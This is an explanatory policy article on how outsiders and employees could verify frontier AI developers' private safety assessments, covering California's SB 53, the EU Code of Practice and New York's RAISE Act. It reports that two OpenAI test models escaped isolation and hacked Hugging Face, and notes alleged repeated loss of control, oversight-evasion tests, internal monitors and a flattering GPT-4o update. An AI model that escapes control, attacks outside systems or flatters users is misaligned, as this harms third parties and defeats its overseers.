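# Private safety-process requirements for AI developers and how employees could verify them

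## What a private process requirement is, and why it is hard to check

A private process requirement is a rule that makes a company carry out and document a defined safety activity, but does not make it publish the findings. In artificial intelligence (AI), these rules apply to the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The activity is usually some form of risk assessment, such as testing whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or will sabotage its assigned work. The rule may come from a statute, a regulator's order or the company's own written policy. In each case, outsiders have great trouble telling whether the company obeyed the rule, and its employees are best placed to tell.

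### Doing, achieving and telling

A process requirement obliges a developer to carry out specified steps, whatever the results. For example, a rule might require the developer to test a new model's ability to break into computer systems, and file a signed report, before staff begin to use it. A developer that does this has complied even if the report is alarming. A performance standard requires a particular result. It might forbid any use of a model that breaks into more than a stated share of test systems, and leave the developer to work out how to stay under that limit. A disclosure duty requires the developer to tell somebody its results, good or bad. By itself it need not require any testing, since a company that has run no tests has no results to disclose.

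Lawmakers who would prefer a performance standard have no agreed threshold to put in it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, searched the safety policies of twelve developers for a stated maximum of acceptable risk, and every developer scored below 25% on that point. The policies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. A process requirement doesn't need a numerical threshold, but a developer can satisfy it with a badly designed process, so it matters a good deal who can inspect the record. Actual laws mix the types of requirement. California's statute on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, while their reports on models used inside the company go to the state in confidence.

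### Use inside the company

Outsiders know least about internal use, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and some to run only there, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its owner as a private advantage than as a product. A model used only internally has no customers who could report problems with it. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence that companies do or do not apply full safety assessments to such models.

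Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic arranged its first 24-hour review of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) before opening an early version to widespread internal use. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the document of test results that a developer issues with a model, that it wanted assurance that the model would not damage its infrastructure. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own.

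For those six weeks, the public could not have known whether Anthropic had carried out the review or skipped it. The phrase "for the first time" in the system card suggests that earlier models went into widespread internal use without such a review, which outsiders also had no way of knowing.

Anthropic's policy calls for regular risk reports, which gather the evidence for and against serious risk from its models. A report must cover a model in internal use if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The most capable model in the report then current was an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. In *joanv's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, joanv asked for clarity about the dates, and the discussion turned to whether the February report should have mentioned Mythos. One participant suggested, as a possible defence, that the extra risk may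 not have been clear on the first day of internal use. The public record fits both that explanation and the view that the report should have mentioned Mythos, and only someone who saw what Anthropic's assessors knew on 24 February could tell which is right.

### Who sees the result, and what a checker can ask

Privacy comes in degrees. A developer may publish a result, as Anthropic did with the Mythos system card. It may send the result only to a regulator, or to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. It may share the result with some or all of its staff, or only among the few people who wrote it. An engineer may have read a report that the regulator receives only in summary, while the regulator may hold other documents that most engineers have never heard of. The same document can also circulate in several versions, with more text removed for wider audiences.

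Whoever the checker is, there are four questions to ask:

1. Did the company carry out the process at all?
2. Did it do so on time and in full?
3. Is the record accurate?
4. Did the process affect the decision?

A calendar entry and a report would be almost enough to show that the 24-hour review of Mythos took place. To establish that it was timely and complete, a checker needs a time stamp from before the launch on 24 February and a list of the tests the reviewers planned, to compare with the tests they ran. To establish that the summary is accurate, the checker needs the raw results or a tester willing to confirm that the summary matches them. The review's effect on the launch decision is the hardest to establish, because the model passed. The checker would want to know who had the authority to delay the launch, and whether that person would have done so if a bad result had come in the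 last hour.

### What a skipped assessment looks like from outside

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer carried out a required assessment. The developer then begins internal use and publishes nothing. The rule permits silence after a reassuring assessment, and a developer that skipped the assessment would be expected to stay silent too. Because silence is equally likely in either case, the outsider's estimate should stay at 70%. The developer would also publish nothing if managers had overridden an alarming assessment. Being careful therefore earns a developer no more outside trust than being careless, which removes one of the ordinary reasons to be careful.

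If a developer promises to publish safety reports, outsiders can at least see when one is missing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing anything about its safety tests, although it had promised the White House it would publish reports on significant new models. During those weeks, observers knew that Google had not published a report but could not tell whether it had done the tests.

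One can also ask the companies directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, and seven outside experts assign the grades. For the July 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous survey.

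Three of the questions deal with internal use. In one, the institute asked whether outside safety tests had finished before or after "broad" internal use, when many teams have the model for normal work. OpenAI answered that they had finished after, as it had in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 survey. One other company answered "before" in 2026, and the other three respondents didn't answer. The question covers only outside tests, so OpenAI's reply doesn't show what its own staff had tested by then. Still, the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use begins.

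The institute also asked what level of safety testing each company requires for broad internal use. The table lists the replies alongside what the institute could find publicly about each company's monitoring of its internal models.

| Company | Testing required for broad internal use (survey reply) | Public plan for monitoring internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Other": describes its monitoring, and adds that work on evaluations, safeguards and procedures is speeding up | A model reviews the full conversations of internal coding agents and alerts the company to suspect actions |
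| Z.ai | Formal rules, less stringent than those for outside release | None found, though its survey reply lists logging and live monitoring |
| Anthropic | No answer | Central logs of all critical AI development work, with AI analysis, tied to a capability threshold |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Extra safeguards for certain models if an assessment finds the risk from internal use unacceptable |
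| Meta | No answer | Regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Survey not returned | None found |

In the Winter 2025 survey, one company said it had no formal requirements for internal use, and another said it required the same effort for internal and external use. These replies are useful, but they are only assertions. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it, must assume that official reports are truthful, and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A blank in the middle column may mean that a company has no rule, or that it has a strict rule its legal department is cautious about disclosing. The wording of an answer also affects whether it can be checked. Anthropic said its approach to safeguards is a "nuanced rigorous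 approach" that varies with the product and the use, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would contradict this. OpenAI's claim that its monitor covers all standard internal coding agents is easier to check, because an employee who ran such an agent without the monitor would know the claim was false.

Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, instead read the frontier AI frameworks that twelve developers had published. These frameworks are the developers' written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The researchers drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole effort. Two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments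 higher scores than phrases like "we may consider", and two more reviewed the scores for consistency.

In the April 2026 version, overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%. But Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious.

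The more serious limit, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they scored whether a framework describes a process, but could not score how good the process is or whether anyone follows it. A developer will therefore score too low if its practices are better than its documents, and too high if they are worse. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of the second case, because it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a short published account of a model and its tests) after committing to share evaluation results. They write that outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without independent auditing. Seven of the twelve frameworks also scored zero on internal audit, meaning that they contain no commitment to have a unit inside the company check its processes and report to the board.

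### The case for keeping results private

The most familiar reason for a rule to let a developer keep its findings private is commercial secrecy. An honest assessment of an unreleased model describes what the model can do, how the testers drew out its abilities and often how the developer trained it. Publishing the assessment months before launch would give competitors those details. Even advocates of publication accept some of this argument, as discussed below.

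Security is a stronger reason for keeping a process private. A description of how a company monitors its models for misuse also shows people how to avoid being caught, and a detailed report on a dangerous capability may help someone use it. Privacy can also improve testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prototype safeguards and unpublished material, including the design of its monitoring system, and that this access allowed more rigorous stress tests. OpenAI could hardly have made the same material public. Some evaluators want confidentiality too. According to OpenAI, the UK institute and its US counterpart prefer to keep the full findings of some of their tests private.

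Privacy also encourages candour. People who expect plaintiffs, journalists and rivals to read their work write defensively, and they leave out unfinished tests and disagreements among colleagues. Worse, a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look for problems. A private process requirement removes that reason and obliges the company to look. If the purpose of an assessment is to inform the managers who make the decisions, a frank document that few people read may do more for safety than a bland one published widely.

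It is unclear how much publication suppresses candour. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and that it was not confident it had found all such problems. This is candid, but nobody outside the company can compare it with what the same people would have written for colleagues alone.

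### The case for publication

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the opposing case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier, but they agreed on transparency. They first argue that the leading companies all say they want citizens to settle AI policy through democratic deliberation, yet the public, and even many experts, don't know what the companies are building. This ignorance, they argue, can lead to clumsy laws that do harm, or to no law where the facts called for one.

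Ball and Kokotajlo are most concerned about power. They argue that a company could build a system with world-changing capabilities more or less in secret, and that only the company and perhaps senior officials in the American government might know about it. They call this imbalance incompatible with a republican form of government. Their objection also applies to partial secrecy. Stix and colleagues recommend a middle course called targeted transparency, in which developers share safety information about internal systems with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. This would let somebody check the work, but the imbalance would largely remain because the public would still know nothing.

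They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

- A developer would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, as its own safety plan measures capability.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety cases, meaning structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. No regulator would have to approve them; the aim is to let scientists and the public find the mistakes.
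- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks would have legal protection.

The proposal allows for secrecy where it seemed justified. A developer would disclose that a model had reached a capability, but not how. It could redact the public version of a safety case to protect intellectual property. The federal AI Safety Institute could share information about a capability without naming the company.

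Transformer adds two practical benefits of public disclosure. First, outside experts catch errors that well-meaning insiders miss. OpenAI's own tests missed a flaw in a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering, and the article suggests outside experts might have caught it. Second, people who must defend against a danger need to hear about it early. If a model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, biosecurity specialists outside the company need to prepare, and a private report would not warn them.

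Redaction does not settle the disagreement, because the developer usually decides what to remove, and a reader of the public version cannot judge what the missing passages would have changed. An outside evaluator can sometimes help. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published findings on an OpenAI model after the company had reviewed the text, and stated that the review had not altered its conclusions. That statement is valuable because METR had seen the text both before and after the review.

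Commercial secrecy, security and candour are reasons for withholding an assessment's findings, but much weaker reasons for withholding the fact that it took place, its date, the model version it covered and the name of the person who signed it. Publishing the date would reveal to rivals that a new model exists, though a delay of a few months would remove most of the harm. If a developer published only these details, outsiders still could not judge whether the record was accurate or had influenced anyone. But the developer would have made a definite claim about the first two of the four questions, and its staff could compare that claim with what they had seen.

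## California's confidential reports on models used inside the company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), usually called SB 53, pairs a published safety framework with confidential reports to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026.

An earlier draft would have made the internal-use assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed the switch to confidential summaries among the changes lawmakers made to answer opponents. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final Act provides for neither publication, which would have let anyone examine an assessment, nor independent audits, which would have let an auditor examine one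 without making it public.

### Which companies must comply

The Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later rounds of training, so a model can cross the threshold after its first run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers are required to have a framework and to report on internal use.

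Outsiders can usually estimate a company's revenue, but they often don't know how much computing power it has used. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, wrote that as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI the only large one. Other companies may well fall under the Act. Google, for instance, has far more than enough revenue to be a large frontier developer, so its status depends on how much computing power it has used, which some of its engineers know but the public doesn't. The Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

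The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A developer does not have to tell the state about its assessments of an internal model for lesser harms, such as leaking customers' data.

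### What a framework must cover

A framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
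5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that it actually carries out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

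The Act lets a developer choose its own thresholds, tests and deadlines. The Assembly committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The developer must then "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

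### The path of one assessment

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that its safety team will assess every new model for sabotage and hacking before more than fifty engineers can use it. The team finishes a 60-page assessment of a new model, and the engineers start using the model. The company does not have to publish anything at this stage, because the Act requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to third parties. If the company keeps the model to itself, it never has to publish them.

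Instead, the company must send a summary of the assessment to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and gives to the office in writing. The Act does not expressly let the office reject a schedule. The office receives the summaries through a secure web portal. The page that links to the portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes the Act's sentence about summaries but contains no instructions on what to put in one.

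For models used inside the company, the Act requires only "a summary" of the risk assessment. The company doesn't have to name the model, date the assessment or list the tests, so a single page calling the risk acceptable might be enough. The Act is more specific about other reports. A report on a critical safety incident must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as one. A public report on a newly released model must include the results of the risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

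The summary may also arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. A developer that followed the same timetable and reported at the end of each calendar quarter would have filed on 31 March, after five weeks of internal use. The Act does not require a developer to wait for the office's reply before staff begin using a model.

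The office must restrict the summary to personnel with a specific need to know. The summary is also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets journalists and other members of the public request state documents. The Legislature's stated reason was that these assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The Act requires the office to review the incident reports that developers send, but not the internal-use summaries, so an official could file a summary unread without breaking the Act. Few officials outside the office are likely to see the summaries. The Act expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not cover the summaries. From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised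 information about incidents, which need not mention the summaries.

The 60-page assessment stays with the company, and SB 53 does not expressly require the company to keep it. The Act's five-year retention rule applies only to text that a developer redacts from documents it publishes. A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years. Under the retention rule, the company could therefore delete the internal-use assessment the day after sending the summary, unless the company had promised in its own framework to preserve it.

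An engineer at the company can read the published framework and may know whether the safety team tested the model in time. But the Act gives her no right to see the summary, so she may be unable to check whether it matches the assessment.

### Does the Act require an assessment at all?

The reporting clause covers "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Taken literally, it requires a company to report assessments it has made but doesn't require it to make any, so a company that has made none has nothing to disclose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the clause as a duty to disclose "any assessment" to a state agency.

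On that reading, the state office faces the same uncertainty as the public. If a quarter passes without a summary, the office cannot tell without asking whether the company had no new internal model to assess, skipped an assessment, or failed to send the summary.

The rest of the Act supports a stricter reading. It defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and it requires the framework to address internal use. A document with no process for assessing internal use would arguably not count as a compliant framework, and publishing a non-compliant one is a violation. If the framework contains such a process, the developer must carry it out. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally in light of its purposes. So developers probably do have a duty to assess internal use, but they set the content of that duty through their own written promises.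 The Institute for Law & AI treats a breach of those promises as a violation of California law, which also means the law protects employees who report one.

How much this achieves depends on the wording of the framework. If the framework promises that the safety team will assess every model before more than fifty engineers use it, the company breaks that promise when a fifty-first engineer gets access to an unassessed model, and several people are in a position to know. If the framework instead says that the company "assesses risks from internal use as appropriate", the company could reply that it had considered an assessment and judged it unnecessary. Even an investigator with all the company's records would struggle to show a breach.

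The Act therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend vague language, because a developer can pay a penalty for breaking a precise promise but is much less likely to pay one if it never made the promise. Stelling and colleagues had already found plenty of vague wording in frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily. Publication discourages vagueness, since critics can compare companies' frameworks and a company that weakens a commitment has to justify the change in public. However, a company can change its rules up to 30 days before publishing the new version, so employees who check its conduct against the framework on its website during that time may be using an outdated document.

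A court might hold that a framework is too vague to describe an approach and therefore does not comply. Until a court or the Legislature settles the point, a developer that specifies its process more carefully is more exposed to enforcement.

### Penalties and the people who can seek them

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Since the ban is not limited to public statements, it appears to cover the confidential summaries too. A company that skipped an assessment and then sent the state a summary of it would be in much more trouble than one that sent nothing.

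There is an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who reads the safety team's signed report and then tells the state that testing is complete is probably protected, even if the team made an error. If she sincerely believed testing was complete but never asked the team, she would have a harder time showing that her statement was reasonable. In either case, the dispute would depend on what she knew when she made the statement, and most of the evidence of that would be inside the company.

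A large frontier developer can incur a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a year without assessments would count as one violation, four (one for each missed report) or one for each model.

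Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so an employee, customer or member of the public who suspects that a company skipped its assessment cannot bring the case. The Attorney General would first have to learn of the problem, but the summaries go to a different office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

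### The first year

There appears to be no public count of the summaries developers have filed, and no public record of a penalty under SB 53. Because the summaries are confidential, people outside the state government cannot tell whether OpenAI has filed any. In January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be required to file them.

The Act's first serious test concerned incident reports rather than reports on internal models. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the attack to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain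 why. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers had narrowed parts of the definition in 2025 to cover only events that caused actual harm.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the Act to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for possible serious incidents. The request also raises a second uncertainty about the confidential summaries, because the Legislature never defined "internal use". A developer might argue that engineers testing a model in an isolated environment are not yet using it. If that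 argument held, the state would never receive the developer's assessments of that stage, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in August. He announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that his office was also demanding information about other cybersecurity incidents. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

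These allegations resemble conduct that SB 53 prohibits, but the state sued under other laws. Its two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. But it also wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and the surrender of any profits from the alleged wrongdoing, which SB 53's penalty clause does not include. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, so the Attorney General did not have to sue under it.

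The complaint also suggests that the state's enforcer, the Attorney General, knew little about the problem. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to him that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI disputes this account. It told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

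California has begun to reconsider its reliance on unaudited reports. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Newsom signed on 9 September. They set criteria for independent verification organisations and require the state to establish a registry of AI auditors by 2029. The audits they cover include assessments of the internal processes a company needs to comply with state law, a description that would fit an SB 53 framework.

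Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order to speed up work on further changes. He wanted expert advice within two months on the proposals listed in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. One proposal would have an independent organisation verify the frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 already requires. Another would add loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident.

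### Federal attempts to override the Act

The Trump administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, suggested in a notice that it might use its authority to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing the idea (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). President Trump also signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In September 2026 he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that commits the companies to "robust internal controls", but it is voluntary and does not replace SB 53.

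The Act does not apply where a valid federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, which developers can then follow instead. A developer that switched to federal incident reporting would still have to send California its confidential summaries on internal use, which this option does not cover.

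## European and New York rules on reports to regulators and records kept on file

The European Union requires much fuller documents from AI developers than California does. Under its AI Act, companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market must assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from what those models can do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to send some reports to a regulator and to keep other records in case the regulator asks for them. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies almost entirely on reports, although an earlier version relied more on records.

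### What signing the Code means

Signing the Code is voluntary. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* describes it as non-binding guidelines that help companies demonstrate compliance with the Act, and mentions that leading companies had signed it, with notable exceptions. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this in some other way, while a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way to demonstrate compliance.

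The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

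The Act's duties for these companies began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's AI Office does this work. Models already on the market when the duties began have an extra year, as Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the office cannot enforce the rules on them until August 2027.

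### The framework and the model report

A signatory first writes a framework, which must be "state-of-the-art". California does not set that standard. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires and the people responsible for each part of the process. It must also name trigger points during development when the company will run quick tests, and estimate when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of computing power or the number of people with access. For example, a company could promise to test a model before giving more than 50 engineers access to it.

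At least once a year after a model goes on the market, the company must check whether it has followed its framework, list every instance in which it did not and give the reasons. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office the framework and any updates, but doesn't expressly require it to send this list, which may stay in the company's files until the office asks for it.

Before putting a model on the market, the company must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then describes the assessment and safeguards in a model report, which the AI Office receives without redactions unless national security law requires them.

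A checker can largely answer the last two questions, whether the record is accurate and whether the process affected the decision, from the model report. On accuracy, the company must include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more. An official can therefore compare the company's conclusions with some of the raw test material, which is impossible with a one-page summary that might satisfy California's rules.

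The company must explain how it decided to proceed, whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and what would invalidate its justification. Because this is the company's own account, an executive who had settled on a launch date before the tests began could still write a plausible one, and the colleagues who attended the meetings would be the ones who could tell whether it was true.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | How long the company must keep it |
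|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the company approving it; approval must come at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | Not stated |
| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has a shorter interim report | Not stated |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of approval; at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions | Not stated |
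| Detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | On request | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Account of the risk process and key decisions | On request | Not stated |
| Information on serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Five years |

The AI Office can ask a signatory for an account of key decisions. The signatory must keep track of those decisions, but it need not hold the information in one place, and it may compile the account after the request arrives. An account written after the request is poor evidence that the work took place a year earlier. To establish that, the AI Office would need the original test logs and messages, with their dates.

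Under the Code, a signatory must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. It need not publish a summary of the report on a model that qualifies as no riskier than one it has already assessed. The Code gives employees no right to read the unredacted versions. It mentions leaders explaining the framework to staff, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

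### How far the Code reaches internal use

The Code defines "use" of a model to include the developer's own use, and a signatory promises to proceed with development or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. As written, the Code therefore requires the company to make that judgement before its own engineers start using a new model.

The deadlines, however, depend on when a company places a model on the market. A company that followed the timetable of Claude Mythos Preview would owe its model report on the day of release, six weeks after wide internal use began. The report would have to describe how the company had used the model, including any use in building or supervising other models, but the AI Office would learn about those six weeks only after they had ended. If the company never released the model, it would owe no model report, and the ten-year retention period would never begin.

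The AI Office might still learn about such a model indirectly. When a signatory reports on a model it sells, it must outline how it plans to develop that model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so. The outline could reveal that a stronger internal model exists, but not whether anyone assessed it.

### New York's RAISE Act as amended

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has two signed versions, and it is easy to find the wrong one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE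 Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The rewrite changed what the state could check. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the earlier terms required a large developer to keep documentation of its safety protocol for five years, show unredacted versions to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, and hire an independent auditor every year. The old wording, as copied in Counsel Stack's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, also required the developer to keep the dates of every revision. Lawmakers dropped both the audit and the state's access to that file. The five-year rule in the final Act is the same as California's, so it doesn't cover internal-use assessments.

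The final Act follows SB 53 closely. It uses the same thresholds for size and computing power, and the New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same ten matters for a framework to cover, including catastrophic risk from internal use. A large developer must also send the state confidential summaries of "any assessment" of that risk. As in California, this leaves it unclear whether a company that has made no assessment must send anything. The Act also uses California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Developers must report such incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face if New York had judged, as California did, that the event fell below the threshold for a critical safety incident.

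New York's regulator nevertheless has several advantages over California's. Developers send their summaries to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), a developer needs DIGIT's agreement to depart from a quarterly schedule, whereas in California it only has to give written notice. The department's current guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT may pass summaries to other agencies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who enforces the Act. However, like its Californian counterpart, DIGIT is explicitly required to review incident reports but not summaries.

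Registration may be the most useful difference. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its contacts and, for a private company, its main owners. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement and requires DIGIT to publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such list. The bill also lets DIGIT write rules, including ones that add reporting requirements.

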